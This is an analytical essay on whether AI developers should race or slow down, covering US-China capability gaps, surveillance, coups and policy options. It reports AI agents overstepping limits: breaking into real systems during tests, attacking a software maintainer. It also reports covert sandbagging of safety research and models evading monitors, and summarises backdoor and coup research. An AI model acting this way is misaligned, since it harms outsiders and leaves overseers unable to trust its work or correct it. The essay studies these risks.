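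Competition can also encourage precautions, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes in his November essay that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and that rivals copy the racing too. Amodei partly agrees, admitting that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The Race to the Top probably works best for precautions that cost little. In its own policy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard only when the cost is comparable, and even then it doesn't promise to wait.

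### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. But in September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

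Other developers had milder versions of the same problem. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that everything was a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) judged that the models were misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

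In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario, which let it examine whether the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, in which case it may not have meant any harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This suggests that confusion about the simulation was not the main problem, at least in this scenario.

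Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test. The drop in attacks could come from better training or from the models detecting the test.

These failures resemble the "bounded misalignment" that Barak described, because the agents were mostly going too far in pursuit of their assigned tasks. They also fall well short of loss of control, since the companies could still pause training, retrain the models and tighten their tests.

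### Worse safety research and weaker monitoring

OpenAI found a subtler problem in November. Its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research, so they gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told it was research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The model instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

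This weakens one argument for racing, that more capable models will help researchers make AI safe. At those rates, a team would need about 1.6 times as many attempts to complete safety work as to complete the same amount of capabilities work. The gap may not apply to other kinds of safety research, and developers may be able to remove it through training. But a company that didn't run this comparison could easily believe its safety research was progressing as fast as its other work.

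AI models are also getting harder to monitor. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked to, can better control what their reasoning shows. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

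Researchers asked for the behaviour in these tests, so the results measure what models can do rather than how often models would do it unasked. The results still matter for a race because, if a model's reasoning is harder to read, developers need either more time to test it or a better way to monitor it.

### Haste, misconfiguration or training

The investigators identified mostly technical causes, and they did not blame a deadline in any of these findings. Several of the causes would probably have existed in a slower industry. The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody has observed the same developers without rivals.

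| Failure | What investigators identified | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude models enter real systems** | A misconfiguration that connected tests to the internet, and reckless models | Quite possible |
| **OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face** | Agents trying to learn how the test was scored | Perhaps less likely, if OpenAI had used the time to improve monitoring |
| **Mythos 5 attacks a software project** | A dishonest model in a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off | Quite possible |
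| **Covertly worse safety research** | A gap that grew during reinforcement learning, with no exact cause found | Likely, but later |
| **Less visible reasoning** | An ability that closely tracks improvements in pretraining | Likely, but later |

The British case is the closest thing to a comparison group. The UK AI Security Institute sells no models and has no commercial rival, yet its test allowed a model to attack an outsider, so careless testing evidently can happen without a race. But the model came from a company that was racing, and a testing institute has to work quickly if developers release models quickly. The four companies can't serve as a comparison group for one another either, since all of them were competing.

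Investigators might also miss haste because they weren't looking for it. METR studied how OpenAI's agents behaved, and Anthropic assessed its models' alignment, but neither exercise would necessarily reveal that a manager had skipped a check to save a week. A lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November comes closer to addressing haste. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Even if that is true, a company can have inadequate safeguards for reasons other than competition.

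The strongest sign that missing precautions mattered comes from OpenAI's monitoring. METR (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when METR began testing the system. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so it evidently could have done more earlier. Closer monitoring might have caught hundreds of agents planning an attack, but it would not have solved every problem, since OpenAI's monitors also missed most of the covertly poor safety work.

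Racing probably matters most because it leaves developers less time to solve safety problems. This is a more plausible account of these incidents than the idea that competition caused them directly. In a slower industry, models would still learn to hide their reasoning as pretraining improved, but developers would have longer to find another way to monitor them. Amodei makes a similar point in his September essay. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to display the relevant problems. Today's models display plenty of them, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei runs an AI company, and his forecast depends on developers using the time for safety.

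### Competition between companies and between countries

The evidence that competition reduces precaution mostly concerns companies. Anthropic's policy refers to other "AI developers", OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer", and Coxon complained about a race between two firms headquartered in the same city. Google adds to the pressure. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Anthropic announced its waiting period, Google DeepMind credited the latest gains in its Gemini models to AI that helps improve AI, the method Anthropic was limiting.

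Competition with China serves mainly as a reason for Washington not to intervene. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters." This reasoning discourages the government from imposing a rule that would stop American companies from undercutting one another, so companies may take fewer precautions even if none of them is thinking about China. Anthropic does respond directly to the foreign risk in one way, by turning away customers that China controls. This costs it revenue but doesn't require it to test its models any less.

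The distinction affects the break-even calculation. If Anthropic cuts a safety test to stay ahead of OpenAI, loss of control becomes more likely, while the chance that China dominates the world may not change at all. If that chance doesn't change, racing is the worse choice however bad Chinese dominance would be. A supporter of racing could reply that competition at home makes American AI advance so quickly that the domestic race cannot be completely separated from the race with China. That is probably true over several years, but it is much less convincing for a six-week delay that binds every American developer, because Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones.

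## Evidence on authoritarian capture abroad and at home

Slowing down has greater downsides for America if its lead is short. In late 2026, estimates of that lead ranged from almost nothing to about nine months, largely because they were based on tests of different skills.

### How far Chinese models trail

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI (2026) gave it nine tests of hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months.

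On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model got 97% of the answers right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public tests overstate the ability of a model whose developer has practised on them, and easy tests can't distinguish a good model from an excellent one. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of DeepSeek's model of solving a given task. This figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results.

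In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in tests of front-end web coding. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi was far behind in hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Hacking is more relevant than front-end coding to the fear that AI will give one country decisive power over another.

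*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, gives the gap as a percentage, using figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

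| Comparison | Chinese models' position |
|---|---|
| **CAISI, nine tests, April** | 8 months behind |
| **DeepSeek's own results, April** | About 2 months behind |
| **Bloomberg Intelligence, June** | 6% behind, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year |
| **UK AISI and CAISI, simulated attack on a company network, July** | 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models |
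| **China Daily, October** | About 3% behind |
| **Mozilla, open-weight models** | 4 months behind |

The percentage gaps suggest that China is catching up quickly, but they can also shrink because the leading models have few questions left to get right. They can't be converted into months either. Overall, the evidence best supports a gap of several months, smaller in everyday coding and larger in hacking. These figures cover only models that developers have released or let others test, so they reveal little about the models that companies in either country have kept private.

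### Chips, copying and the cost of a delay

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. The shortage got worse in November 2026. A US licensing rule that took effect on the 19th aims to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. American companies had also become better at blocking distillation.

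According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of those safeguards, and might not release it until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. According to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

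Other evidence suggests that shortages do less damage than this. Z.AI released a smaller model the same week and says an improved design lets it match models three or four times its size. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credited the companies' efficiency. Chinese chips are improving too. A food delivery company used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers).

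Ideas also spread without theft. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses as its main example o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It showed that letting a model reason at length before answering made it much more capable. OpenAI kept its method secret, but rivals now knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, conclude that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. They concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because those depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. AI depends on both ideas and hardware. Chinese labs can match an idea like o1's within months, but they can't acquire the chips needed to use it on a large scale as quickly.

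For a decision about slowing down, the current gap between American and Chinese AI matters less than what the gap would become. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. Copying can help China catch up with America, but China would need homegrown capabilities to pull ahead.

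Suppose America is eight months ahead in AI and stops development for six months. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead falls to two months. If half of their progress comes from copying, and American companies block that copying, the lead falls only to five months. A six-week stop would shorten the lead by at most six weeks, which is a small part of an eight-month lead but most of a two-month one.

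Parrack is more optimistic and thinks a slowdown might reduce America's overall speed only slightly, if at all. As AI takes over more research, a country with nine times as many chips could run far more AI researchers, and could also put more AI to work in its economy and army. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs apart, and export controls breaking down during the slowdown. The first is a serious problem because if five American companies had equal shares of the nine-to-one advantage, each would have less than twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

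### What Beijing is trying to build

A lead protects against foreign capture only if the rival would use superintelligence to dominate others and would build it if America held back. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* expands on this view. Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says Beijing wants AI that is good enough to spread through the whole economy. Its AI Plus plan aims to bring AI into 70% of industry and later 90%. He thinks only one or two Chinese developers share the American fixation on AGI.

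Spending is consistent with this. Graylin estimates that America spends more than a trillion dollars a year on AI, while China spends $50 billion to $80 billion. Beijing has also been willing to slow its companies down. Earlier in 2026, after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them, apparently to protect Chinese chipmakers. It would probably have accepted the chips if it believed the first superintelligence would rule the world.

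China also regulates AI more closely than America does. Graylin says the country's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release, and he cites this as proof that China would not simply race ahead if America slowed down. But the checks cover political messages, such as a chatbot's views on Tiananmen Square, as well as safety, and they may not test whether people could lose control of a model. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models.

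On the other reading, China could still race for AGI if its priorities changed. DeepSeek's founder has said that his goal is AGI. The Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic, which sells competing models and supports tighter chip controls. Low Chinese spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. Spreading AI through the economy also gives a country the engineers, data centres and power stations it would need for a later race.

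China's public behaviour currently fits the first reading better, but it only shows how the Chinese government acts while it doubts that superintelligence is near. American progress could remove that doubt, and racing would then create the rival that supporters of racing fear.

### Facial recognition and unrest

China could use AI to stay authoritarian even if it never builds superintelligence. The best evidence that AI helps is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts, signed between 2013 and 2019, with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

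The study used changes in the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because governments bought more of it where they expected trouble. Weather affects how much people protest, and the police can't control it. In places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI, weather that favoured protests led to fewer of them than it did elsewhere.

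Repression also helped the industry. Companies that won a facial-recognition contract produced about 49% more software products in the two years afterwards, including products for private customers. At least in this industry, the state's demand for control funded research that strengthened that control, which is evidence against the idea that dictatorships stifle the innovation they need.

The data on unrest came from news reports, so a government that became better at hiding protests would look like one that had prevented them. Local governments that bought cameras may also have hired more police, which could explain some of the effect. The study measured protests rather than opinions, so people may have been just as angry even if they protested less.

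In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found 201 deals in which Chinese companies exported facial-recognition technology, compared with 128 for American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. These countries showed no such preference for China's other advanced technologies or for American AI. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but they may not have caused it, since a ruler who is already dismantling the courts may buy cameras as part of the same project.

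None of these cameras needed frontier AI. An American lead in superintelligence research would not have prevented the sales unless America used it to force China to stop. Cheaper American alternatives with legal safeguards might win over some weak democracies, but a government that wants to identify protesters will probably prefer the product without the safeguards.

### Language models as censors

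Language models offer a subtler form of control because they can shape what people learn before anyone protests. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

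Chinese developers train partly on a censored internet, so their models might simply lack the censored information. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the questions in both English and Chinese. The language made less difference than the country the model came from, which suggests that developers deliberately restricted the answers.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek's model with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The model had learned these facts, but its training had taught it to withhold them.

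A curious user can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a fluent answer that leaves out the massacre. Neither study measured whether users changed their beliefs, and people in China have had censored search engines for two decades. The new danger is scale, because a censor used to need thousands of employees to read posts and a model can read all of them.

### From present repression to permanent rule

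These studies show that AI helps a government that is already secure, but not that it can make such a government permanent. The facial-recognition study covers only seven years, and the Chinese Communist Party ruled for more than 60 years before it had any of this technology.

Surveillance made protest in China more dangerous in 2022, but not impossible or useless. That November, people in many cities protested against the government's Covid lockdowns, even though China probably had the densest network of cameras in the world. Police later used phone records and cameras to track down participants, but within weeks of the protests the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

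Today's surveillance systems identify people, but officers still have to arrest them, and officers can refuse. Lasting autocracy becomes much more plausible if machines also make the arrests. No government has done this yet, so no study can observe it. The Chinese evidence shows that rulers want surveillance tools, will pay for them and can use them effectively, but it doesn't show that the tools could replace the people a ruler depends on. Estimating the chance of permanent capture requires other evidence on that point.

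### How a democracy could lose its checks

That replacement is the first of three dangers in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and it applies to democracies too. A modest force of loyal robots could be enough for a coup, even if the rest of the army were still human. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in barracks once the outcome looked certain.

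Secret loyalties are the second danger, and researchers have tested some of what they would require. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to hide the trigger better. A secretly loyal model could likewise behave normally until it recognised a chance to serve its master.

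Auditors can detect a model's hidden goal under good conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data discovered the goal, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging for a company that gives outsiders such access, but much less so for a secret military project. The study also tested a fairly simple goal that researchers had planted for the exercise, not one that a plotter had hidden with help from the company's best AI.

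The third danger is exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought compares it to a huge private staff of brilliant strategists and hackers, which no general or party leader has ever had. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says AI companies are a particular worry because they own the data centres, understand the models best, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day.

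### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms sought by the Pentagon, which was already using Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit any lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Anthropic said it supported most military uses of AI. It objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also argued that current models were not reliable enough to use lethal weapons without human oversight.

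The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which officials said was already illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. Officials objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do within the law, arguing that an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a supplier approves.

Anthropic refused to give way by a February 27 deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably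 illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

Both sides had a point. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit if the law permits what voters would never accept, and the government writes many of the rules that decide what is lawful. But a company's chief executive is unelected, and if generals needed his permission, he would have the kind of private power over an army that Forethought warns about. Congress could resolve this by writing the two limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon without giving Anthropic a veto.

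The dispute also tested how well a supplier's refusal works as a check on government. The refusal made the issue public and led to a court case, which a soldier's quiet refusal might not have done. But the Pentagon had a replacement supplier the same day. Competition lets a government switch suppliers, which makes it harder for any one company to coerce the government but also harder for that company to refuse its demands.

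### Whether racing makes capture at home more likely

No democracy has fallen to an AI-enabled coup, so the case that racing raises this risk rests on arguments about how one could happen and a few early signs. One sign is how officials justify haste. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth's order to bring AI into a range of military systems, which states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A military that accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed is unlikely to spend an extra year checking its systems for secret loyalties.

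Secrecy is another route to domestic capture. To keep model weights from Chinese spies, a developer has to limit who can access them and what employees may discuss. Those measures make foreign capture less likely, but they also exclude many of the people who might notice that a model favours the company's leader. A company can reduce this trade-off by vetting outside auditors and giving them access, but excluding them is easier when it is in a hurry.

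The risk of capture at home depends most on how centralised the race is. A race among several companies spreads capability, so a plotter in one of them would face rivals with models nearly as good. A single national project would put the best AI, the largest supply of chips and the strictest secrecy under a few officials. It would also be the obvious response to Parrack's worry that China might pool its chips while America did not. The form of racing that best protects against a determined foreign rival is therefore also the most likely to help a faction take power at home.

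Slowing down can also concentrate power, depending on what companies delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, who used it to repair software before criminals could attack it. That was sensible, but it gave a few organisations abilities that everyone else lacked. If companies delay releasing their models while research continues, the gap between insiders and the public grows. Delaying the training itself, as Anthropic did in November, doesn't have this effect.

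These risks could also arise at different times. A faction could misuse exclusive access to American AI as soon as the AI was good enough, whatever China was doing. Foreign capture would require China to decide to race, overcome its shortage of chips and then turn a lead into control over other countries. On the evidence available in late 2026, a delay of a few weeks would do little to increase the risk of foreign capture, and a secret crash programme could add more risk at home than it removes abroad. If China began pooling its chips for superintelligence, the foreign risk would grow, and so would the pressure to centralise American AI development.

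## Policies judged by their effect on both risks

Governments adopt particular measures rather than a general policy of "racing" or "slowing", and each measure may change the chances of loss of control, foreign capture, capture at home and war. America could tighten its chip controls and delay its training runs at the same time. Judging each measure separately shows where a government must trade one risk against another and where it could avoid doing so.

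Many of the measures below appear in the policy essay Amodei published in June. He makes a good case for them, but he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and most of the measures have no track record yet.

### Chips and model weights

Export controls work because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Amodei says American controls on the chips and the machines are a major contributor to the country's lead in AI. He supports two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls, and wants other democracies to adopt similar controls so that China can't buy the same goods elsewhere.

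Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between its releases suggests that the controls slow Chinese companies. That supports the claim that controls reduce the risk of foreign capture, though delaying a company's next model is far from preventing a dictatorship.

They could raise or lower the risk of loss of control. Fewer well-equipped projects would mean fewer chances for one to go wrong, and a longer lead could leave more time for safety work. But a rival left slightly behind may gamble on dangerous technology, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

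Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and foreign inspectors would find domestic chips harder to count than imported ones. So controls that protect America's lead now could make a later agreement harder to verify. They could also raise the risk of war, because China has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories if it can't buy their best chips. Or they could lower it, because a Chinese army with worse AI might be less confident of winning.

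Securing model weights has fewer drawbacks. Amodei wants strict security standards for companies that build advanced models, regular break-in tests by friendly hackers, and cooperation with the government against the most dangerous attackers. Better security makes foreign capture less likely and keeps powerful models away from people who would use them carelessly. It may also help against misalignment, because a barrier that stops a spy from copying a model out of a data centre could also stop the model from copying itself out.

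The effect on capture at home depends on whom the security restricts. A coup becomes harder if even the chief executive can't secretly alter a model, but if the rules only keep out junior staff and independent auditors, fewer people can see what the leaders are doing. Security also can't stop rivals from learning which ideas work, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. And a rival that can no longer steal a model may be more tempted to sabotage the data centre that holds it.

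### Outside tests

Amodei's testing law would apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An outside tester would check each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the model. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

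Outside testers have found problems that developers missed or tolerated, as METR did with OpenAI's monitoring. This is only one case, though, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Private testers might also be lenient with the companies that pay them, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

The longer testing takes, the more it helps China. Amodei complains in the same essay that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. If AI models took even a tenth of that time, they would wait about nine months, as long as the highest estimates of America's lead. A three-week test would reduce that lead very little. The content of the tests also matters. Amodei warns that a rigid list of requirements could leave companies spending 95% of their compliance effort on things that matter very little, while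 omitting some of the biggest risks.

His June proposal also leaves a gap if the "deployment" it lets the government control means only release to customers. A company could then use an untested model internally to build its successor, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Blocking a release would do little to slow research, so America would keep more of its lead but have less protection against loss of control. Outside evaluators embedded in each company could help close this gap.

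Testing could make capture at home more or less likely. The four dangers don't include hidden loyalty to a company's leader or a president, so a secretly loyal model might pass. The government could also use its power to block models to punish companies that annoy it. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and his company's dispute with the Pentagon suggests they would need to be strong.

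### Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons

The June essay also proposes limits on what the American government may do with AI at home. Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around privacy law. He would also give anyone facing a government lawsuit or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

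These limits would hardly weaken America against China, since Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons to defend themselves against countries such as Russia. But a robot army built for a foreign war could still obey an illegal order at home, so a ban on domestic use works only if someone can enforce it against the person giving the orders.

Amodei proposes giving judges or a legal panel an off switch, or training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. Either would make the ban much stronger, but enemy hackers could target an off switch, and a weapon trained this way could misidentify whose orders are legitimate. The rule on bulk data has no such military drawback. It would make it easier for officials and suppliers to refuse a plainly illegal order, though it would not stop a government willing to break the law.

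### A coalition or a single project

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate safety rules, defend one another with AI and share its economic benefits. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones he proposes for America. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

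Common safety rules would reduce the risk of loss of control by preventing members from undercutting one another. The shared supply chain would make foreign capture less likely, because China would find it harder to play one supplier off against another. The rule against repression could protect people at home, but each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. If an American president broke the rule, the other members might not expel the country with most of the computing power. They would have some leverage, since Taiwan makes many of the best chips and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to make them.

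Amodei also wants the coalition to make clear the disadvantages of staying outside, and to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain committed to repression. Mutual defence might deter a Chinese attack, or China might see the coalition as encirclement and act before the coalition grew stronger. China could join in principle, but its government would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power.

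A single national project would pool American chips and researchers under the government. It would end the race between American companies, so none would need to cut a test short to beat another. It would also address Parrack's worry about divided chips. But it would make a coup easier, and China could reasonably see it as preparation for dominance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a national project lowers the chance of loss of control by 2 percentage points and the chance of foreign capture by 3, but raises the chance of capture at home by 6. If all three outcomes are equally bad, the project adds one percentage point of risk overall. Leaving aside any extra risk of war, it does more good than harm only if capture at home is less than five sixths as bad as either of the other outcomes. Strong checks on the project could reduce the added risk of capture at home, but courts, inspectors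 and Congress would need access to work that the project's leaders would have strong reasons to classify.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In late November, the two leading American developers proposed different ways to restrain the whole industry. OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes, and Amodei wants to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, describes the first as a question of how much smarter than people AI should get and the second as a question of how fast it should advance.

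OpenAI's proposal depends on a measure called perplexity. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, so a score for prediction is a good guide to progress. If a model always assigns a probability of 1 in 8 to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that assigns the right word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4.

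Developers often express the same result as a loss, the average over all the words of

−log₂ p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. The weaker model has a loss of 3 and the better one a loss of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so either figure can serve as a limit. Companies would have to use the same text, because a model that predicts news articles well may do worse on computer code.

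On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a policy based on the measure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman think people could be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

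In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their statement, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

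That is a little harsh, because outsiders can test how well people can monitor a model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that monitoring is getting harder, so a serious version of the first limit might apply soon. But as long as each company judges its own monitoring, the company that most wants to continue will probably be the easiest to satisfy.

The proposed promise among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and it would make foreign capture more likely if it held American models back for long while Chinese models kept improving. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, which would address this problem if China agreed to them.

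Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Companies measure loss before that stage of training, so one could stop just short of the limit and make the model far more capable afterwards.

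Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning is an example of a countervailing risk. A limit on loss might slow the part of training that loss measures and encourage more reinforcement learning, during which GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research got worse. Kaplan's objections don't rule out using loss alongside other measures, which is how Pachocki wanted developers to use it. But publishing two loss curves doesn't settle where a limit should be, who would enforce it or how to include China.

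### Amodei's speed limit

On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei called for a legal speed limit on self-improvement that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. He argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest version of the loop, in which each new model immediately starts work on the next, and gives researchers time to study the model first.

The length of the wait makes a large difference. If training a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, each helping to build the next, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. Real training takes time, so the true numbers would be lower.

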